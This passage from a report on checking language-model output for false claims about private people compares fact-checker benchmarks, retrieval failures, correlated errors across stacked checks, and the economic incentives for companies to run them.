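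The easiest way to reduce the work is to check fewer claims. Only two of the five claims about Doe could seriously harm him, so an integrator could run a grounding check on the whole paragraph and use web searches only for those two.

### What verdicts on single claims leave out

Two true claims can imply a false one. "Doe closed his shop in March 2020. In April, police announced arrests in a plumbing fraud" suggests that the two events are connected, but a checker that tests each sentence separately finds nothing wrong. Chiang and Lee describe a related failure, in which a sentence joins two true facts with a false "because". A splitter that preserves stated causes can catch the false "because", but the sentences about Doe's shop contain no such word. The integrator would have to ask a model what an ordinary reader would conclude from the whole paragraph, then check that conclusion as a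 separate claim.

Opinions can also contain invented facts. "After what he did to his elderly clients, I wouldn't trust Doe with a deposit" is an opinion that assumes Doe did something to his elderly clients. A checker designed to skip opinions may miss that assumption. Claimify reduces this risk by rewriting mixed sentences to keep only the checkable part, but this works only if the model identifies that part.

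A paragraph can also mislead by omission, for example by reporting a fraud charge and leaving out the acquittal. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews that do this without stating anything false. Language models are poor at noticing omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations. They removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then had language models score each flawed note and its correct version. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling flawed notes from correct ones when a fact had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when one had been removed.

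Changing the wording of the instructions didn't fix this. It helped to reverse the check by listing the facts in the original conversation and then looking for each one in the note. The two methods that did this still found only 25 and 37 percent of the notes with omissions. The integrator of the reputation tool could likewise list every outcome reported in the retrieved documents and check that the summary includes each one. This wouldn't help if the search had failed to find the acquittal.

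The hardest limit on checking claims about Doe is how little people have published about him. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure. Current models are better, but evidence about obscure people is still scarce, which affects the checker as much as the model.

When records about a famous person don't mention an event, that can be evidence that it didn't happen. Min and colleagues' raters could reject a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned it. No page lists everything that has happened to a Springfield plumber, so finding no report of a conviction proves very little. A checker that relies on the open web will return "unsupported" for an invented conviction and often for a real one too.

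When a register is complete, a search that finds nothing does count as evidence. If the county's criminal records are complete and searchable by date of birth, the integrator can use them to settle whether Doe was convicted. Without such a register, the integrator can instead display a conviction only if it finds a matching court record.

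## How many false claims the checkers catch

Given the right document, the best checkers catch about three quarters of the claims that the document doesn't support. Checkers that have to find their own evidence catch between a third and two thirds. These figures come from tests on news summaries, encyclopedia facts and chatbot answers, so they are only a rough guide to how likely a checker is to catch a false accusation against John Doe.

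### Tests that supply the document

LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark for grounding checks. It combines eleven datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported by an accompanying document, and its test portion contains 29,320 claims. The benchmark scores a checker by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims it catches and the share of supported claims it accepts. A checker that flags every claim or none scores 50 percent. Each dataset has equal weight in the final average, so a set of 358 claims counts as much as one of 16,371.

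In November 2026 the best systems scored about 79.5 percent. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51 for GauntletScore, which gives each claim to two or three language models and combines their answers. The best system on the public leaderboard, a single model called nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45. The difference is too small to be meaningful, because chance alone could move GauntletScore's result by about a point either way.

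Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, so they had an interest in a good result. As precautions, they stopped changing the system before testing the first claim, ran every claim once and published all the verdicts, so others can recalculate the score. But nobody outside the company can rerun the system, because its code and the identities of its models are secret. The benchmark's answers are also public, and any of the competing systems may include a model that saw them in training.

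The average does not show the choice between two kinds of mistake. Hobbs and Hinson also scored two of GauntletScore's component models separately on the same claims.

| | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GauntletScore | 77.2% | 18.1% | 79.5% |
| First model alone | 66.6% | 10.9% | 77.9% |
| Second model alone | 66.3% | 11.6% | 77.3% |

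GauntletScore's balanced accuracy is less than two points higher than the first model's, but it catches about 11 more of every 100 unsupported claims and wrongly flags about 7 more of every 100 supported ones. The first model might be a reasonable choice for a homework app, while a tool that publishes accusations should probably use GauntletScore or a stricter checker.

A single general-purpose model can be stricter. Hobbs and Hinson asked the third component, a frontier model, one question about each of 2,992 sampled claims. The model caught 79.5 percent of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 20.3 percent of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy was not significantly different from GauntletScore's. A small integrator may therefore get a similar catch rate by sending each claim and its source document to a good commercial model.

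Results also vary a great deal with the material. These are GauntletScore's rates on five of the eleven datasets:

| Material | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences from Wikipedia and their cited sources | 92.7% | 28.8% |
| Output of models given retrieved documents | 90.8% | 15.1% |
| Long answers to questions | 88.7% | 10.1% |
| Answers to questions written by experts | 59.5% | 39.5% |
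| Summaries of full-length news articles | 57.9% | 5.0% |

The second row is closest to the reputation tool's design, and its result is encouraging. The last row is closer to the kind of error that would hurt Doe. A typical news summary in this set has several sentences and is mostly right, but gets one detail wrong, such as swapping two sides or misstating a quantity. The same is true of a paragraph that gives Doe's town, opening year and reviews correctly but reports an accusation as a conviction.

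GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims in the news summaries and had the best balanced accuracy on the leaderboard for that dataset. The first model alone caught 21. With so few cases, GauntletScore's true catch rate on such material could be roughly 45 to 70 percent. GauntletScore got 15 claims right that the first model got wrong, eight of them because it checked the summary one sentence at a time.

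On the experts' questions, every leading system had a balanced accuracy of about 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. An integrator that picks a checker by its average accuracy could get results this poor if its product handles similar questions.

### Tests that make the checker search

LLM-AggreFact is easier than checking a live product's output because the claims are already separated and the evidence is supplied. Zheng and colleagues instead gave each checker whole chatbot answers. The checker had to extract the claims and label each one as supported or unsupported, in most cases after searching the web. Their first test set contains 22,532 claims. The second contains 6,954 human-labelled claims and is the fairer comparison, because EAVer and VeriFastScore were trained on data from the same source as the first.

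The table shows the share of unsupported claims that each checker passed as supported, so a lower figure is better.

| | First set | Second set (labelled by people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **With search** | | |
| EAVer (8-billion-parameter version) | 42% | 36% |
| VeriFastScore | 38% | 36% |
| FActScore | 57% | 47% |
| FIRE | 64% | 48% |
| VeriScore | 55% | 50% |
| SAFE | 64% | 66% |
| **Without search** | | |
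| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 90% |

The search-based checkers passed between 36 and 66 percent of the unsupported claims. The true share may be higher, because Zheng and colleagues scored only claims that a checker had extracted in wording close to the answer key's. An accusation that the checker never extracted would not appear in the table. They also report a combined accuracy score instead of a false-alarm rate, so the table doesn't show how many supported claims each checker would have removed.

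Without search, a model can only compare a claim with what it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.8 did this better on the second set than most of the search-based checkers, which ran on the older GPT-4.1. That wouldn't help Doe, about whom no model has learned anything. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passed about nine in ten unsupported claims. A firm that just asked it whether each sentence about Doe was true would nearly always get a yes. Zheng and colleagues made EAVer by training the same model to search and weigh evidence, which reduced the share of unsupported claims it passed on the second set to 36 percent.

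EAVer was right about 80 percent of the claims it judged with low confidence, but only 67 percent of those it judged with medium confidence. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to broad searches. For example, a search about Einstein's Nobel Prize finds pages that mention both 1921, the year of the prize, and 1922, when he received it. Claims with unusual names lead to narrower searches and better-matched pages, so EAVer might check claims about people with unusual names more accurately than claims about people with common ones.

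A checker can also have high overall accuracy but perform poorly on the claim the customer cares about most. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected answers from eleven language models to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each of the 1,913 claims in those answers against web pages from approved sources. They also marked each claim as a main claim, which directly answers the question, or a side claim, which only adds something related. For example, if the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a statement that it is free is a main claim, and a remark about hospital charges is a side claim.

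Niwa and colleagues then tested six models as checkers. Given a page that contained the deciding passage, all six were less accurate on main claims than on side claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant for three models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6 percent, but judged only 67 percent of main claims correctly, compared with 77 percent of side claims. GPT-5.1 had almost the same overall accuracy and judged 70.7 percent of main claims correctly. When a customer asks whether Doe is trustworthy, a fraud conviction is about as direct an answer as the tool can give, so the integrator should measure its checker separately on main claims like this one.

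In the same experiments, all four open models did much worse when they saw the original question and the whole answer along with the claim. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 93 percent of claims as supported, up from 54 percent, although it was told to judge only the claim. Niwa and colleagues suggest that the open models treated the surrounding answer as evidence. The two commercial models were much less affected. For firms that want to run a small open model as the checker, it is safer to restore the missing names and dates within the claim, as described earlier, and send the checker only that.

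### Missing evidence and misread evidence

If a checker passes a false claim about Doe, the integrator needs to know whether the search failed or the judge misread the results, because a better search engine would fix only a failed search.

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the evidence and keeping the judge the same. They used four sets of claims, covering general web claims, biomedical research and climate change. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they replaced passages found by search with passages chosen by human annotators. They tested two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, so the gain could be different for a current model.

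They also ran a small experiment with Claude Opus 4.8. On 63 general web claims, it was right 81.0 percent of the time with no evidence and 87.3 percent with the annotators' passages, but only 38.1 percent with poor evidence from a simple word-matching search. The pattern was the same on 55 climate claims from social media, but the differences were smaller: 69.1 percent with no evidence, 70.9 percent with the annotators' passages, and 60.0 percent with the search passages.

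The high score without evidence is probably due partly to the choice of claims. The general web claims came from published fact-checks, and Opus may have read about many of them in training. A checker judging claims about an unknown plumber would lack that advantage and still have the poor search results.

Small differences in the test scores are unreliable because some of the labels may be wrong or debatable. Two language models reviewed 40 apparent errors from the tests, and both classified 38 percent of them as problems with the answer key. Usmanova and colleagues therefore disregard differences below about 5 points, and a gain of 14 to 22 points is well above that threshold.

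Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the evidence for 293 claims from the collection to the verdict. They checked every claim twice with an open model with 9 billion parameters. In the first run, the checker searched small collections of evidence that human annotators had already selected. In the second, it searched the full sources, which were about 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for claims from the news, an average of about 730 archived web pages per claim.

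Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points between the two runs, with the largest drop, from 65 to 36 percent, on claims from the news. The next table breaks down the errors on claims for which annotators had identified evidence.

| What went wrong | Small collections | Full collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The evidence was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search didn't find it | 0 | 28 |
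| The search found it, but the software left it out of what the judge read | 2 | 3 |
| The judge had the complete evidence and the verdict was still wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

Nearly all the errors came after the search when the checkers had easy evidence, but with the full collections, most came before the judge read anything. The second column is less exact than the first, because for the news claims Pavlíček and colleagues could establish only that the checker had reached the right web page, not necessarily the right passage. Their result still fits with Usmanova and colleagues' finding that poor retrieval greatly worsens results, and it also shows that many errors would remain even with perfect retrieval.

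Some of those remaining errors would not harm Doe. In 33 of the 56 cases, the final verdict was "not enough information" even though the evidence settled the claim. A tool that displays only supported accusations would hide those claims.

A more dangerous fault appeared in five of the 33. The judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but then entered the verdict "supported". A software rule compared the verdict with the judge's own notes on each passage and, because they disagreed, changed it to "not enough information". Without that rule, all five false claims would have passed.

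Another rule was less successful. It required extra proof for claims that seemed to report what someone had said, which it identified using a list of verbs. The software wrongly treated "states" as a verb of speaking in a claim that 35 percent of revenue "goes to states". The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were right. That is too many correct verdicts to lose for ordinary claims, but an integrator might accept the loss for accusations.

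For 65 of the Wikipedia claims, the correct verdict was "not enough information". The checker gave that verdict for 49 of them when it searched the small collections, most of which contained nothing on the claim's subject, but for only 14 when it searched all of Wikipedia. In 48 of the 51 errors, the judge declared the claim supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't examine whether good evidence supported these new verdicts, so some may be defensible. But finding pages on the right subject seems to make a checker more likely to decide questions that the pages don't settle. This could happen with Doe's supposed conviction, because a search could easily return pages about Doe and pages about plumbing fraud, but none that connect the two.

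More searching didn't recover the lost accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues also tried an agent that chose its own searches and cost more to run, using about nine model calls per claim. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it was right 54.2 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for a single search. The difference could be due to chance.

The model was not unusually poor. Ten models from eight families judged the 293 claims using identical evidence, and their accuracy on the news claims ranged from 48 to 72 percent. About two thirds of the news claims were false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66 percent, and only two of the ten models did better. Verdicts can also change between runs. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated one set of 293 requests without changing them, 20 verdicts changed. An integrator that tests its checker once on Doe's paragraph therefore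 can't be sure of getting the same verdict the next day.

### How many of the alarms are right

An integrator can replace the invented rates in the report's first example with measured ones. Suppose the reputation tool produces 10,000 claims about named people, 100 of them false. With GauntletScore's average rates, the checker catches 77.2 percent of the false claims and wrongly flags 18.1 percent of the 9,900 true ones. The second row changes only the number of false claims, and the third uses GauntletScore's rates on news summaries.

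| | False claims | Caught | Passed | Sound claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average rates | 100 | 77 | 23 | 1,792 | 4% |
| Average rates | 2,100 | 1,621 | 479 | 1,430 | 53% |
| News-summary rates | 100 | 58 | 42 | 495 | 10% |

In the first row, the checker flags about 1,790 accurate claims along with the 77 false ones, so about 24 of every 25 alarms are mistaken. The check is still useful because it reduces the share of false claims among those the customer sees from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. But the tool has to delete or re-examine almost a fifth of its accurate claims.

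The figure of 2,100 comes from real answers, in which 21 percent of the claims that Niwa and colleagues' annotators could settle were wrong. At that rate, slightly more than half of the alarms are correct, and reviewing them is clearly worthwhile. However, 479 false claims still get through, making up nearly 7 percent of the claims the customer sees. A current product answering ordinary questions should have an error rate below 21 percent, because the models that wrote those answers are mostly from 2023 and 2024 and the questions concerned rumours. The integrator has to measure how much lower the rate is, since the value of the check depends on it.

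Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 to have three annotators verify one claim. At that price, reviewing all the flags in the first row would cost about $14,000, or $182 for each false claim stopped. Reviewing those in the second row would cost about $23,000, but only $14 for each false claim stopped. A firm could reduce these costs by paying one reviewer instead of three, or by sending only accusations for review.

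Blocking a whole paragraph whenever one claim fails is hardly practical at these rates. If the checker's mistakes are independent, a one-paragraph summary with 20 sound claims has only about a 2 percent chance of passing without a false alarm. If the firm checks only two accusations in it, the chance rises to 67 percent. This favours the selective approach described earlier, in which a classifier picks out accusations and the claim checker tests only those.

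All these calculations assume that the checker would treat false statements about people the same way it treated unsupported claims in LLM-AggreFact. No published result confirms this assumption.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark that tests whether a document supports a claim does not measure whether the claim is true, because a document can support a false claim or fail to support a true one.

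Many unsupported claims are true. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked claims in biographies of people well known enough to have Wikipedia articles, using both the person's article and web searches. The article supported only about two fifths of the claims that web searches supported, so a checker limited to Wikipedia would flag the rest. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29 percent of their claims, although they had pages to consult for nearly all of them.

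A claim can also be false even though the document supports it, as when the document is the criminal record of another John Doe. A test like LLM-AggreFact would count "supported" as the correct answer, so a checker would gain a point for approving the accusation against the plumber. A checker could therefore get a perfect score on such a benchmark and still approve every error caused by a shared name.

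No public benchmark appears to measure how many false accusations against private people a checker catches. Several projects come close.

Monperrus, the computer scientist who tested models on his own biography, also tested whether other models could find the errors. He gave five judge models a list of the false statements he had already found, so they only had to match the text against it. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, found 87.5 percent of the errors present, and 99 percent of the errors it reported were real. As he notes, this method can't detect a new falsehood, which the reputation tool has to do. He also has no known namesake, so his test didn't cover one of the main risks for Doe, being confused with someone of the same name.

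The test of private-person defamation in *Apertus 1.5* is relevant, but it measures the model that writes the text, not a checker that reads it. The developers give no rate for the results, only a description. They judged the results good enough to release the models because other widely used open models did worse. An integrator therefore can't calculate how many false statements its own checker would need to catch.

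In Germany, a 2026 research competition asked systems to identify defamatory posts. The task description, *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), counts a post only if it is a disparaging value judgement and "not a factual claim". A calm report of a conviction Doe doesn't have could not qualify, though calling him a crook in abusive terms could. A system could therefore win the competition without being able to catch false factual claims.

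Part of the explanation may be that no established field focuses on false model output about real people. In an opinion paper, Magnussen and Böhme treat it as a separate problem, which they call a personal data accuracy failure. They argue that privacy research on language models concentrates on models that reveal true information, that methods for making a model forget data are only a partial remedy, and that research on hallucination covers errors of every kind.

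Building the missing test would take a lot of work but would not be especially difficult. Researchers could use court records to find pairs of people with the same name, only one of whom has a conviction. They would write the same sentence about both, give the checker the mix of documents that an ordinary search returns, and count how often it stops the false sentence and keeps the true one. To estimate a catch rate of around 77 percent to within 3 points, they would need about 760 false accusations, more than 13 times the number of unsupported claims in the news-summary test.

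## What several checks in a row achieve

If one checker misses a third of the unsupported claims, the obvious remedy is to add another. The API provider could check each reply and the integrator could check the final paragraph, so a false conviction would have to get past both. But checkers' mistakes usually aren't independent, so multiplying their miss rates usually gives the wrong answer. If the mistakes were independent, two checkers that each miss a third would together miss a ninth, and three would miss one in 27.

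### The arithmetic of two checks

Call the two miss rates m1 and m2. If the errors are independent, the share of false claims that get past both checkers is m1 × m2. In general it is

joint miss rate = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

where r is the correlation between the misses. It is zero when one checker's miss gives no information about the other's, and close to 1 when both miss almost exactly the same claims.

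Two of the models inside GauntletScore catch 66.6 and 66.3 percent of unsupported claims on their own, so they miss 33.4 and 33.7 percent. If their errors were independent, 11.3 percent of unsupported claims would get past both (0.334 × 0.337). If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, 22.4 percent would get past both, about twice as many (0.113 + 0.5 × 0.223, where 0.223 is the square root of 0.334 × 0.666 × 0.337 × 0.663).

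The same formula gives the share of sound claims that both models wrongly flag, using their false-alarm rates of 10.9 and 11.6 percent. The pair's performance also depends on whether one objection is enough to block a claim. The table assumes that the two models' misses are as correlated as their false alarms, although in practice the correlations can differ.

| Correlation | Either can block: caught | Either can block: false alarms | Both must object: caught | Both must object: false alarms |
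| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 89% | 21% | 44% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 16% | 55% | 6% |
| As high as possible | 67% | 12% | 66% | 11% |

If the two models' errors are independent, letting either model block a claim raises the catch rate to 89 percent but nearly doubles the false alarms. Blocking a claim only when both models flag it almost eliminates false alarms but catches fewer unsupported claims than either model would alone. If the models make nearly the same errors, adding the second changes almost nothing under either rule, and the firm still pays for it.

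A firm can adopt the stricter condition for blocking without noticing. If a classifier picks out accusations and a claim checker tests only those, the tool withholds a false accusation only when both programs flag it. If the classifier recognises 90 percent of accusations and the checker catches 77 percent of the false ones, the pair stops about 69 percent. GauntletScore similarly counts evidence against a claim only when two of its models agree. Hobbs and Hinson say this is why it catches slightly fewer unsupported claims than its strictest model alone.

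Some correlation is hard to avoid because material that is hard for one checker tends to be hard for others. On summaries of full-length news articles, the two models in the table caught only 37 and 33 percent of unsupported claims. Even if their errors on that material were independent, 42 percent of those claims would get past both models. Doing this calculation separately for each of the benchmark's eleven datasets and averaging the results gives a joint miss rate of 14 percent instead of 11. Any tendency of the two models to miss the same sentences within a dataset would raise the rate further.

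### How often checkers miss the same claims

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares two checkers on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. One was Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a verdict and a probability without generating text. The other was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which cost 187 times as much to run. Their balanced accuracies were almost equal, at 73.3 and 73.8 percent. The counts below follow from the published results.

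| | Unsupported claims caught, of 198 | Supported claims wrongly flagged, of 297 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev alone | 152 | 54 |
| Astra alone | 170 | 79 |
| Either objects | 174 | 91 |
| Either objects, if errors were independent | 191 | 119 |
| Both object | 148 | 42 |

Astra missed 28 unsupported claims, and Jev missed 24 of those 28. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only six or seven misses. The correlation between their misses is about 0.60, somewhat worse than in the middle row of the earlier table.

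Adding Jev to Astra therefore catches four more unsupported claims and wrongly flags 12 more supported ones. In a reputation tool that checks 10,000 claims, 100 of them false, those rates would mean about 2 more catches and 400 more false alarms. The sample is small, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the gain looks too small to justify the extra false alarms. An integrator can often catch more with a single checker by lowering its cut-off, so a second checker is worth buying only if it adds fewer false alarms for each extra catch than lowering the cut-off would.

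Two checkers can disagree often without the lenient one adding much to what the strict one catches. Astra and Jev disagreed on 75 of the 495 claims, and Do Rosario and Atef emphasise that the two systems make different errors. But most of the disagreements arose because Astra was stricter. Only Astra rejected 37 of the supported claims, and only Jev accepted 22 of the unsupported ones.

The same caution applies to *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which compared Perplexity's decision model with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on text that a source document should support. The two had practically identical balanced accuracy. Perplexity's model missed 31.5 percent of the faulty responses and raised false alarms on 3.2 percent of the good ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9 percent and raised false alarms on 28.8 percent. These rates show that gpt-6-sol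 is far stricter, but not whether Perplexity's model would catch anything gpt-6-sol misses.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of judges:

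effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Ten judges built on small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three judges that were more accurate, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. These equivalents measure how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how often a majority is right.

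Errors overlapped much less between the leading models and the small open ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. But adding weak judges can lower accuracy. On one test set, a majority vote of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for a mixed panel of eleven.

Asking the same model repeatedly helps least. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated samples from one model behaved almost like copies of each other. If an API provider and an integrator use the same model as their checker and give it the same evidence, their two checks amount to little more than one.

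### Votes and cascades

Majority voting, another way to combine models, can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

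A panel can learn how much weight to give each member instead of counting votes equally. RAIM, a system by Onofri and Di Pietro (2026), does this with ten small open models and also tests whether the panel is likely to beat its best member. According to Hobbs and Hinson's summary, RAIM's balanced accuracy on eight benchmarks was about 2.9 points below that of a leading commercial model, at roughly one sixty-fourth of the price. That may be good value for a small integrator. The result doesn't support the idea that ten cheap checks together give near-certainty, though the comparison alone can't show how much of the gap comes from shared errors and how much from weaker models.

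In a cascade, a cheap checker decides the claims it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive one. This mainly saves money. Do Rosario and Atef simulated a cascade in which Jev, the cheap checker, sent about 30 percent of claims to Astra, the expensive one. The cascade cost $2.92 per thousand claims and missed 19.2 percent of unsupported claims, while Astra alone cost $8.93 and missed 14.1 percent. It cost about the same to send a similar share of claims at random, and the test was too small to show that choosing them by Jev's confidence was more accurate.

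Other cascades have done a little better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a different task, choosing between two answers, and found it 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41 percent of the price. Liu and colleagues' cascade beat the best single decision model by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of five types of error. They chose its settings on the same examples they scored, so the gains would be smaller on new text.

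A cascade can't correct an error that the first checker makes confidently, because no other checker reviews it. Sending such errors to a second checker may not help much anyway. In a test of grading against written criteria, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated Jev's confident mistakes in 242 of 252 verdicts.

### Checks that use different information

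Changing what a checker reads can help more than changing the model. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true claims, altered a number or a name in some of them, and asked three small models to judge each claim from memory. The correlation between the models' misses was 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. All three models accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors were independent, about 3 times as often for numbers and 18 times as often for names. When the same models also received a trusted reference, no altered claim got past all three.

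The usual precaution, a review when checkers disagree, would have missed those shared errors because the checkers agreed. Zhou and Lin's references were correct by design, so the result is a best case. With references from an ordinary keyword search, the models still accepted fewer false claims than from memory, but also rejected more true ones.

In the reputation tool's worst error, the checks also share a source, but it is a document instead of training data. If the tool retrieves another John Doe's criminal record, a grounding check against that record will pass the conviction, whichever company runs it. Each grounding check misses nearly 100 percent of these errors, so multiplying the miss rates still gives nearly 100 percent, and it hardly matters whether the misses are correlated. A third or fourth grounding check would make almost no difference, but a simple comparison of licence numbers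 would do more.

The position of a check matters for the same reason. The API provider's check misses every error that the integrator's software introduces afterwards, so only the integrator's check on the final output can catch those errors. An average catch rate for the whole sequence would hide this, so an integrator should test combinations of checks separately for each kind of error it wants to prevent. Each test needs only a set of known errors and a count of how many get past every check.

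### Why a second check can weaken the first

All of this assumes that each company runs its check regardless of what the others do. But a check prevents less harm when another is already in place, so a company has less reason to pay for its own.

Suppose the reputation tool would display 100 false accusations a year without checks, each costing its victim $1,000. The API provider and the integrator can each run one of the two GauntletScore models for $20,000 a year, and either can block a claim. These amounts are invented and leave out the cost of false alarms.

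| Who checks | Cost of checks | Remaining harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| API provider only | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| Both, independent errors | 40 | 11 | 51 |
| Both, correlation 0.5 | 40 | 22 | 62 |

The second check is barely worth its cost if its errors are independent of the first check's. At a correlation of 0.5 it isn't worth the cost, and the integrator would be right to drop it or buy a different kind of check.

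Suppose the errors are independent, but the two companies split any damages equally. If the API provider checks, the integrator's check prevents about $22,000 of harm but saves the integrator only $11,000, so the integrator won't run it. If the API provider doesn't check, the same check saves the integrator $33,000 and is worth running. Each company would therefore prefer that the other check. If each wrongly assumes that the other does, neither checks, and all 100 accusations reach customers.

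The economist Bengt Holmström proved a more general result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In his model, each member of a team chooses how much effort to make. Nobody can observe individual effort, only the joint result, and the members divide all of that result among themselves. To make the right amount of effort, a member has to receive the full value of what their effort adds. But if one member receives all of an extra dollar, none of it is left for the others, so no way of dividing the result gives every member the right incentive.

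This means that no way of splitting damages between two companies would solve the problem. Each would have to bear the full cost of the harm it failed to prevent, so their payments would add up to twice the harm.

Holmström's result depends on several assumptions, and relaxing them suggests remedies. If payments don't have to equal the harm, each company can pay the full amount, with an outsider such as the state keeping what the victim doesn't receive. If a court can observe each company's effort, it can penalise the one that didn't check, which is why a negligence rule can work where fixed shares fail. Companies that deal with each other for years may also cooperate to protect the relationship, whereas the model covers a single encounter between self-interested members. The result also assumes that effort can vary smoothly. If a check is all-or-nothing and cheap enough, having to pay half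 the damages may be enough to make each company do it.

When one company does more, another has reason to do less only if the first company's work can replace its own. In the earlier example, a model marks unsourced statements and software deletes them. Neither step can replace the other, and each is more useful when the other company does its part.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A legal minimum might seem to solve the problem, since a company that has to check can't leave the work to someone else. But a weak minimum for the specialist alone can backfire, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues mentioned earlier. In its simplest version, the developer first brings the technology to safety level β0. The specialist, whose role resembles the integrator's, sees this level and can raise it to β1. The finished product earns revenue rβ1, and the developer receives a share δ of it. The two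 profits are

developer: δrβ1 − c0β0²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

where c0 and c1 set the cost of safety work. The squares make each further improvement more expensive than the last. The table applies these formulas with r, c0 and c1 equal to 1 and the revenue divided equally.

| Legal minimum | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
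| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer reaches 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. If the law sets a minimum of 0.38 for the specialist alone, the developer can skip safety work and rely on the specialist to comply. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it complies instead of leaving the market. The developer earns slightly more, and the product is less safe than without the rule. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone has this effect.

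The rule covering both companies doubles the safety level and raises both companies' profits. Each company would gain if both did more, but without a rule, the specialist has no reason to keep a promise to do more once the developer has done its part. A binding minimum for each company prevents the specialist from backing out.

Laufer and colleagues prove that however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share, some weak minimum for the specialist backfires. The proof uses the squared cost formula, and they expect it to extend to similar formulas. It also assumes that the law is strictly enforced and that the developer moves first, knowing what the law will require of the specialist. A minimum can't backfire if it is at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway. If the law also sets a suitable minimum for the developer, the developer can't withdraw its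 effort.

For the plumber, the most doubtful assumption is that safety brings in revenue. A reputation tool's customers want accurate answers, but they may never discover that a conviction was false, and the plumber pays nothing for the tool. If neither company earns anything by protecting people like him, they have no reason to do so voluntarily, so a weak rule would not reduce their effort. A weak rule is a greater danger to general accuracy, because customers can notice it and pay for it. A developer might neglect accuracy if the law required only integrators to provide it.

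## Errors and corrections that get lost between companies

A false accusation can reach a customer even if every company runs the checks it agreed to run. Software may change the text after the last check, or the company that has the information needed to spot the error may not check anything. Dividing the work between companies also makes the error hard to trace and correct afterwards.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, researchers in law and computing, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along its supply chain. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers but little about anyone further away. The firm behind the reputation tool knows which API provider it pays but not which web pages the model's developer used in training, and the developer may not know that the tool exists.

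### Text that changes after the last check

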